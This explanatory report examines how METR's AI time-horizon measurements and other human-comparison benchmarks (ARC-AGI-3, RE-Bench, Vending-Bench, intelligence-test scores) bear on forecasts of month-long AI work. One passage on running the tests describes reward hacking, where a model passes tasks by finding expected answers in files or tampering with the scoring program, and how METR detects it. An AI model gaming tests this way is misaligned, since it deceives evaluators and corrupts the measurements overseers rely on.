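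TH1 had 14 tasks of that length, and METR had measured human times for 6 of them. The new suite more than doubled the number of long tasks without adding any measured times for tasks of that length. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks when it introduced the new suite.

Kwa and colleagues checked estimated times against measured ones using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public software. Its annotators had sorted the repairs by how long they thought each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" group. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes implied by the category. Two repairs from the "one to four hours" group took between two and three hours, about as expected.

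The annotators' times were much too short for easy repairs and about right for harder ones, at least for people new to the code, so they exaggerate how much longer the harder repairs take. Time horizons calculated from SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. Kwa and colleagues think the short estimates may explain part of the difference.

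The same thing could happen at the long end of METR's scale, in either direction. An error that affects only the long tasks would change the estimated growth rate as well as the current time horizon. Suppose the best time horizon rises from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 20 months. That is five doublings, or one every four months. If the tasks rated at 8 hours would really take people 16 hours, there were six doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If they would really take 4 hours, there were four doublings, or one every five months.

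Longer suites make such errors harder to avoid. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. TH2 followed in November with longer tasks, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues, who introduced the suite, cover difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix. The human times for TH2's longest tasks are probably best read as informed estimates that are more uncertain than the number of hours suggests.

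Other researchers estimate human times instead of measuring them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses an AI model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. This method can give almost any task a human time, but the estimates come from the kind of system that the scale is supposed to measure.

### The cost of timing a month of work

A small set of properly timed month-long tasks would be very expensive. Twenty tasks with four attempts each, at 167 hours per attempt, would take 13,360 hours of paid work, more than five times the total for all of TH1. At the HCAST rates of $50 to $100 an hour, wages alone would cost between about $670,000 and $1.3 million. For comparison, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that many academics were shocked when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000.

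Even this budget would probably be too small. If half of the attempts failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, getting four successes would take about eight attempts per task, or nearly 27,000 hours in total. Each attempt would also take a skilled person a full working month, and people with those skills usually already have jobs. If a contractor gave up in the fourth week, METR would have to pay for weeks of work without getting a completion time.

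People would then have to grade the results, because success on realistic, difficult tasks is often too complex for a program to judge, as Kwa and colleagues note. When they had people grade solutions to the issues from METR's own project, the maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 88% to 91%, but the contractors' at only 50% to 60%. Contractors also took more than twice as long per solution. Long projects would therefore need graders who know them well, and those people are the most expensive to hire.

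A cheaper option is to study long projects that people have already finished. METR tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. METR considers the figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and a list of successful improvements omits those hours.

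## From test results to a time horizon

Once METR has a human time for every task, it runs an AI model on the same tasks and records which attempts succeed. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Neither TH1 nor TH1.1 has a task longer than 30 hours, so any figure for a month of work is extrapolated from the curve.

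### Running the tests

METR first gives the model a scaffold and tries it on a small set of practice tasks, to fix failures caused by the setup. The real test uses a separate, larger set. METR now does six independent runs of each task, though eight was typical in early 2026, and limits the time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each run. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs and people have to check the results.

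Much of the checking is for cheating. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file or tampering with the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual reading, and several people then review each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, since too low a limit would turn successes into failures.

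A model's measured time horizon depends partly on its scaffold, the software around it. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes with Vivaria to 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most such differences could have been due to chance, but o3 and an older model, GPT-4o, did significantly better with Vivaria.

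### The logistic curve

METR assumes that success falls with human time along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly 100% down to nearly 0%. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.39 and 0. The curve is then a straight line:

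log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by β. The larger β is, the more quickly the AI model goes from reliable success to reliable failure as tasks get longer. For each AI model, METR chooses the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR sorts the tasks into families of 1 to 20 and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

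Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, which is roughly the position of Claude Opus 4.6. Twelve hours is eight times 1.5 hours, or three doublings. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0 over those three doublings, so β is 1.39 ÷ 3, or about 0.46. (METR's own version of the formula uses natural logarithms of human time, which would make β 0.67 for the same curve.)

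A working month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long as 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings. The log-odds of success at that length are −0.46 × 3.8, or about −1.75, which is a 15% chance. The same calculation gives a prediction for any other length.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 35% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 15% |
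| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 3% |

The last two rows are for tasks longer than any in TH1.1. A working month is more than five times as long as the longest task in the set, so the 15% is correct only if each further doubling in length makes tasks harder by the same amount as the doublings METR has tested. The 3% for a working year is even more doubtful. It would mean that an agent that fails half of its 12-hour tasks could still complete one in 30 year-long projects.

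The top row has a different weakness. METR does not publish 99% time horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and one or two broken tasks could change the result.

### Horizons from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6

METR has measured models released over seven years. The table gives 50% time horizons for some of the best-known models, with 95% confidence intervals for the more recent ones.

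| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
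| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | About 5 to 66 hours |

The first two figures come from TH1, because METR did not rerun models that old on TH1.1. METR published the figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 with TH1.1 in January 2026. In March it corrected an error that had modestly raised the horizons of recent models. Only the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, so the gap between the last two rows is probably a little larger than it looks.

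METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly sampling families at random, then tasks within them, then runs, and refitting the curve each time. An interval therefore shows how much the time horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or for the logistic curve being the wrong shape.

The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 13 times the lower end. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. David Rein of METR warned readers on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval also extends much further above the estimate than below it. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the suite, leaving too few failures to set an upper limit.

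The same model's time horizon can change a lot when the tasks change. METR built TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks to TH1, removing 15 and revising 53. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. METR attributes these changes mostly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It suspects the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

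A forecaster should therefore compare models only on the same suite. Switching suites matters less for a date based on a single measurement. Kwa and colleagues' forecast started from about 110 minutes for o3, and using the TH1.1 figure of 121 minutes instead would bring the date forward by only about a month. But the older models' horizons mostly fell and the newer ones' rose, so measured growth is faster on the new suite.

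### What "50%" hides

A 50% success rate at two hours could mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It could also mean that the model always completes half of them and never completes the rest. METR finds that the truth lies in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. (METR gives GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes in this example, the older TH1 figure.)

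The same pattern holds across models. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent and the fitted curve were right, all of a model's runs at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they had the same result 83% of the time. Whether a model succeeds therefore depends heavily on something about the task other than how long it takes humans.

This matters to anyone who hopes to fix failures by trying again. If every attempt at a two-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success on 94% of tasks. With GPT-5's three groups, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed group, that figure would be only about 65%, because the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed would stay unsolved. But users who learn which tasks a model can do will see a success rate much higher than 50%, because they can give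 it only those tasks.

A model with a 50% time horizon of one month would probably show the same split. It might finish some month-long projects nearly every time and fail others however often it tried. The date when such a model arrives would then be a poor guide to whether AI could carry out a particular project.

### Choices that move the result

METR tested how much its figures depend on how it calculates them and published the results in a March 2026 note. Most of the alternative methods shortened the 50% time horizons of recent models. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the best model and had the fewest failures to fit its curve to.

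The note also explains the error that METR had corrected on March 3. Its fitting program had penalized steep curves, a technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks it attempts, and a flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore made strong models' 50% horizons too long and weak models' too short. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6's falling from 14.5 hours to 12.

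**Failures on easy tasks.** The logistic curve has a related problem that METR has not removed. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail even those. When the curve is fitted, a failure where it predicted 99.9% success counts ten times as much against the fit as a failure where it predicted 50%. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which again raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

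A few careless mistakes on very short tasks can make a model look better at long ones. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The changed results are strictly better than the real ones, yet they lower the model's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubles, to over 2 hours.

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, and others let the data determine most of the curve's shape. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the omitted results. A logistic curve with the same β for every AI model predicted them best. Estimating a separate slope for each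 model apparently adds more noise than information.

The shared slope matters for long tasks. METR's usual curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 17% on tasks that take a person a working month, while the shared-slope curve implies about 8%. Both curves fit the available results reasonably well, so the estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of two, even if month-long tasks follow the same curve as shorter ones.

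About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Leaving them out usually changes a 50% time horizon by no more than 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on the research problems in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run of one of these problems, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed.

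Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the model is especially good at optimisation problems, which RE-Bench tests. But only five tasks in TH1.1 come from RE-Bench, and they account for much of the difference between a seven-hour horizon and a twelve-hour one.

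**Errors in the human times.** METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the times supplied by experts are within a factor of four. Even random errors can bias the result, because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too long by chance. A model that completes those tasks then gets too much credit.

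One crude test, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR also used a method called simulation and extrapolation. It added more random errors to the human times, refitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each level of error, and measured how much the time horizon rose. It then extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no errors. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private tasks.

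The backward step is a guess about a range with no data, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The method showed little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, which fits Kwa and colleagues' 2025 finding that noise in the human times hardly mattered. The problem has become serious only because the best models are now close to the end of the suite.

All these alternatives stay inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. They have a moderate effect on a forecast. Lowering the time horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes about 1.2 doublings, which would delay the forecast date by less than five months if the horizon doubles every four months. The delay would be somewhat longer if the forecaster also recalculated the growth rate, because the alternatives lower the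 newest models' horizons most and so flatten the trend.

### A curve in place of the straight line

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's results for 26 AI systems. They kept a single slope for all the systems, as METR's own comparison had favoured, but replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend:

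log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂(human time))

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never fall. It is the same for every AI system, so data from all 26 help determine its shape. METR had earlier tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each system.

Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller version based on item-response theory, which designers of school exams use to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here AI systems take the place of pupils, and tasks take the place of questions. A task's difficulty depends partly on its human time, partly on its family and partly on features of its own. Because repeated runs at a task tend to have the same result, this version counts eight identical results from one task as less evidence than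 eight independent ones.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An AI system that can do tasks at the short end of that range can do most of those at the long end. The new method gives substantially different estimates for systems with horizons in that range, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and a few of these estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. Going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one was a much smaller improvement than it appeared on METR's chart.

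To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each method to four groups, used it to predict results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group in turn. One of their four scores was the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted chance and the result, so lower is better. If a method predicts an 80% chance of success, it scores 0.04 if the AI succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Both new methods beat the straight line on all four scores, under each of three ways of weighting the tasks.

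The improvement is fairly small for any one system, and for most systems it could be chance, so the evidence for it comes from pooling all 26. The improvement is concentrated among systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The new method therefore has little effect on the current time horizon used in a forecast, but it has more effect on the past trend because it moves the earlier points.

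Nguyen and Fithian's fuller method gives each AI system a unitless ability score, α. Oddly, after they rescaled these scores, the scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the new time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are slightly wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on the chart, and neither method uses release dates to calculate a horizon.

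The difference between ability and time matters for tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the straight line should continue for these tasks. The curve could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become much steeper. They illustrate this with a hypothetical curve because there are no results from which to draw a real one.

In the earlier example, a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours had a 15% chance of completing a month-long task, assuming a straight line. The chance rises to 25% if difficulty increases only half as fast with each doubling beyond 24 hours, and falls below 5% if it increases twice as fast.

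The effect on dates is larger. Going from a 24-hour horizon to a working month takes 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If ability keeps growing at the same pace, the step would take less than six months on a scale half as steep and nearly two years on one twice as steep. TH1.1 cannot show which case is right, because its longest task is only slightly longer than a day.

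### Running out of hard tasks

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The formula shows why a saturated suite stops giving reliable time horizons. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours should fail half of the 16-hour tasks and more than half of the longer ones, but TH1.1 has so few tasks in that range that each one strongly affects the result. METR also estimated the human times for most of these tasks rather than measuring them. A model that passed every run would have no finite time horizon, because a longer horizon would always fit its results slightly better.

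More runs would not help much, since a model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. METR needed longer tasks. The long tasks added in TH1.1 had already helped, lowering the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate with TH1 to 2.3 times.

The tasks in TH2, the suite from Kinniment and colleagues' November report, are longer and more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the TH2 results show that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

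A horizon measured on TH2 can't simply be added to the table of TH1.1 horizons, because TH2's tasks differ in kind as well as length. Even the change from TH1 to TH1.1 moved some models' horizons by more than half, though those suites shared most of their tasks. If a new model has a longer horizon on TH2 than Claude Opus 4.6 had on TH1.1, part of the difference may come from the tasks. Finding out how much requires testing older models on TH2 as well.

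Longer tasks give forecasters some evidence about the part of the curve they previously had to guess, but that evidence depends on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. If every estimate were too high by a factor of four, a horizon in that range could be too long by two doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate.

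## Comparing planning, memory and long projects with human performance

Calculating a time horizon requires a figure for how long people take on each task, and for most tasks of a day or more METR has only estimates. Other comparisons with people don't need those times. Researchers have given AI systems versions of human intelligence tests, counted the moves that people and AI need to solve an unfamiliar game, and given both the same number of hours to work on the same problem. One proposal would also keep METR's tasks but replace the 50% pass mark with the human success rate.

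### Tests of mental ability

Psychologists have long studied intelligence by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came out of this work, divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities. Each ability is worth 10 points, so AGI means a score of 100.

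| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories. The tasks tested include recalling the main conflict in a film from last weekend and formatting a balance sheet to a standard explained earlier in the week. Models can hold a lot of text in view while they work, and developers use this as a substitute for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this substitute fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

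On this scale, planning is worth only one point out of 100. The sample question is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities, given which flights exist and when a friend is free. GPT-5 got the point, even though METR estimated its time horizon at a few hours, so full marks for planning are not evidence that a model can plan for months.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, uses the score to make a forecast in Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). He gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The article considers each missing ability and concludes that ordinary engineering will probably supply most of them, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja later wrote in a note on the article that newer models had strengthened this view.

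A straight line through the GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals reaches 95 in about September 2028, close to Khoja's even-odds date. But the line is based on only two totals, and none of the increase between them came from memory storage. A model with full marks for everything else and none for memory storage would score 90, so reaching 95 requires at least five points from the one ability that had shown no progress. The forecast is therefore largely a guess about when somebody will solve memory.

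The total also depends on how the abilities are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights and doubts that a system that cannot retain new information counts as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which low scores pull down more than they do an ordinary average. GPT-5 scores 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The average of these scores, weighted or not, is around 40%, but their geometric mean, with a small number replacing the zero, is 1.9%. If the same method combined all ten abilities, GPT-4 would score almost nothing and GPT-5 about 15%, and a straight line through those totals would reach 95% in about 2038. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the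 ten scores.

Google DeepMind has proposed a more careful comparison but has not published results from it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a list of ten faculties, including "executive functions", which cover planning, self-restraint and switching between approaches. They would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people each system beats. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning and attention. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate the link. Forecasters therefore can't yet use the framework to estimate when AI systems will plan over months.

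### Solving an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests planning more directly. It is a collection of small puzzle games in which the player sees a coloured grid, has a few controls and gets no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. The well-known claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that someone could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

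The score depends on how many moves the AI makes, since a player who understands a game needs fewer of them than one who tries things at random. For each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

The human figure is the median result among people who finished the level, or the worse of the two middle results if an even number finished. If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%. If the AI needs 100, it gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth.

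When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored nearly 7%. The launch models were therefore failing almost everywhere, and wasted moves were a minor part of the problem. Two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the 160 recorded games covered by ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, they sometimes abandoned a correct theory of a game or kept a wrong one.

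Scores then rose sharply. The July figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize. Two November posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz give the latest scores on the standard setup.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
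| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. With these memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at its best effort setting without them. The Decoder reports a similar dispute in July, when OpenAI objected that the official test discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action.

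*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the score to the harness, another name for the scaffold. The developer's features that GPT-6 Astra used were for managing its own context, not for playing these games. A person also remembers what they were thinking one move ago, so the higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. Constantin's objection would be serious if the harness contained strategies for the games. With a harness from Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and zero on another.

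With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it learned to win. The 99.9% run was still expensive, costing about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

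#### What the jump means for forecasts

In March, AI scored more than 99 percentage points below people on this test, and the next few models showed no progress. A forecaster who used the gap to estimate how long AI would need to catch up would have been badly wrong, and the lack of progress would have added to the error, because most of the gap closed within six months.

This is partly because a percentage score can stay the same while a model improves. A model that is getting better at working out rules may still lose every game until it can work out all the rules, and then suddenly win. Squaring the efficiency makes the late rise even steeper, since cutting the moves from twice the human number to the human number raises a level's score from 25% to 100%. A time horizon is less prone to this because its tasks range from seconds to many hours, so some are usually near the limit of what a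 model can do.

Some of the gain may also come from practice on similar games. The foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier tests, citing a model that used the correct colour codes for an ARC puzzle without being given them. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes practice less useful but doesn't rule out a gain from it.

We should not dismiss the test just because AI has now passed it. François Chollet, who designed the series, said in advance that fast improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. GPT-6 Astra can evidently explore a new environment, form a theory of it and plan accordingly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but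 expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize has a similar reservation, because its games have fixed rules and definite endings.

For planning over months, the bigger limitation is that these games take people only about eight minutes. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks but failed nearly all of the games, so human time is a poor guide to difficulty when the kind of task changes this much. A forecaster also can't use a perfect score on the games to predict when AI will manage a project that lasts months.

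### The same number of hours

In 2024, METR's original RE-Bench study compared human experts with AI agents on the seven machine learning research problems that are now part of METR's task suites, under equal time limits. With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

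People gained much more from the extra time, which suggests that the agents of 2024 were quick to find easy improvements but bad at building on them. However, each person worked for only eight hours, so the scores for budgets longer than that, including the 32 hours, are the best of several separate attempts. The agents did best when METR divided their time into many short runs.

The working time at which people overtake AI is an attractive yardstick because researchers could follow its growth across generations of models without deciding how long any task "takes". It was a little under eight hours in 2024. To find out whether it had reached a month, however, METR would have to pay experts to spend a month on each problem.

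METR's later tests don't provide that trend, because they use only the eight-hour pass mark. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect record on one problem is a big improvement on 2024, but it doesn't show whether people would outperform it again with a second day or week.

### A simulated business

Another approach is to simulate a long project and compare AI and human results. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones over thousands of steps.

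Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, more than twice a human player's $844. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Some agents misread a delivery date, concluded that the business had failed and never recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up, so a longer context alone would probably not have prevented them.

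The human comparison is very weak because it consists of one person who played once, for about five hours. It can't show how often people fail, which is what a forecaster most needs to know here. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, and in November 2025 the best model finished with about $5,500. Nobody played the full year, so this large gap is between AI and an estimate rather than a human result.

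Simulated time is also easy to mistake for human time. A year in the game passes in hours, and the agent never has to wait six weeks for a bank to reply or replace an employee who quits. The test is useful for finding agents whose performance breaks down during long runs, but it doesn't measure how long the work would take a person, so forecasters can't place its results on METR's scale. No particular increase in bank balance obviously corresponds to running a real company for a year.

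### How often people fail

METR usually measures an AI by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from early 2026, points out that people also complete fewer than half of the tasks when the tasks are long. The success rate on METR's curve for its human baseliners falls to 50% at 98 minutes and 22% at 16 hours. By that standard, GPT-5 had already overtaken them, with a horizon of 137 minutes in the same data.

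The post argues that "human level" should mean succeeding as often as people do. If people finish only a small share of month-long tasks, requiring AI to finish half of them sets the bar above human level. The post argues that this share depends on the project, in response to the objection most readers would raise, that professionals finish month-long projects all the time. METR's longer tasks are also harder, so a month-long task on the same trend might be closer to proving a difficult theorem than to building an ordinary website.

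The alternative is to find the length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. With METR's logistic curves, where α sets the height of a curve and β its steepness, the crossing point is:

log₂(crossover length) = (α for AI − α for people) ÷ (β for AI − β for people)

GPT-5's success-rate curve starts higher than the human one but falls faster as tasks get longer. The two cross at about 4.5 hours, where both give a success rate of about 36%, and people do better on tasks longer than that.

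This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months in the post's data, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If both trends continued at these rates, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030. Changing the pass mark therefore moves the forecast by almost four years.

#### Why the crossover is so unstable

The formula divides by the difference between two slopes, so the result becomes extremely large when the slopes are nearly equal. The slope was 0.38 for people and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, which gave Claude a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If Claude's slope had been 0.42 with the same 50% horizon, the result would have been about 16 years. The post warns against taking the exact figure seriously.

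A model can even improve its crossover by making more mistakes on easy tasks, because those mistakes flatten its fitted curve. One commenter suspected this had happened with Claude Opus 4.5, and the post's author agreed that the model was somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models. The slope for Opus 4.5 also predates METR's correction of the fitting error that made curves too flat.

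METR distrusts its own human success rates because its pay scheme gave people who were stuck a reason to give up early. A person who quits after three hours counts as a failure, even if they would have finished in five. The human success curve therefore reflects the pay scheme as well as the difficulty of the tasks, and it probably falls too fast as tasks get longer.

The post tests how much this matters by assuming that better-motivated people would succeed more often at 16 hours. The middle column below shows the result of extending each of its human curves to a working month of 167 hours.

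| Human success at 16 hours | Implied success at one working month | Date when AI beats people at every length |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | 7% | September 2026 |
| 50% (assumed) | 30% | December 2026 |
| 80% (assumed) | 73% | April 2027 |

(The post itself gives about 3% for a month on METR's curve, which fits a calendar month of 720 hours.)

The three dates in the table barely differ, mostly because the post fits a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed time. The post uses this curve partly because a standard statistical comparison strongly favoured it over constant doubling, though that result depended on which models the post included. Extending the trend in the slopes alone, which the post describes as less reliable, gives about 2029.

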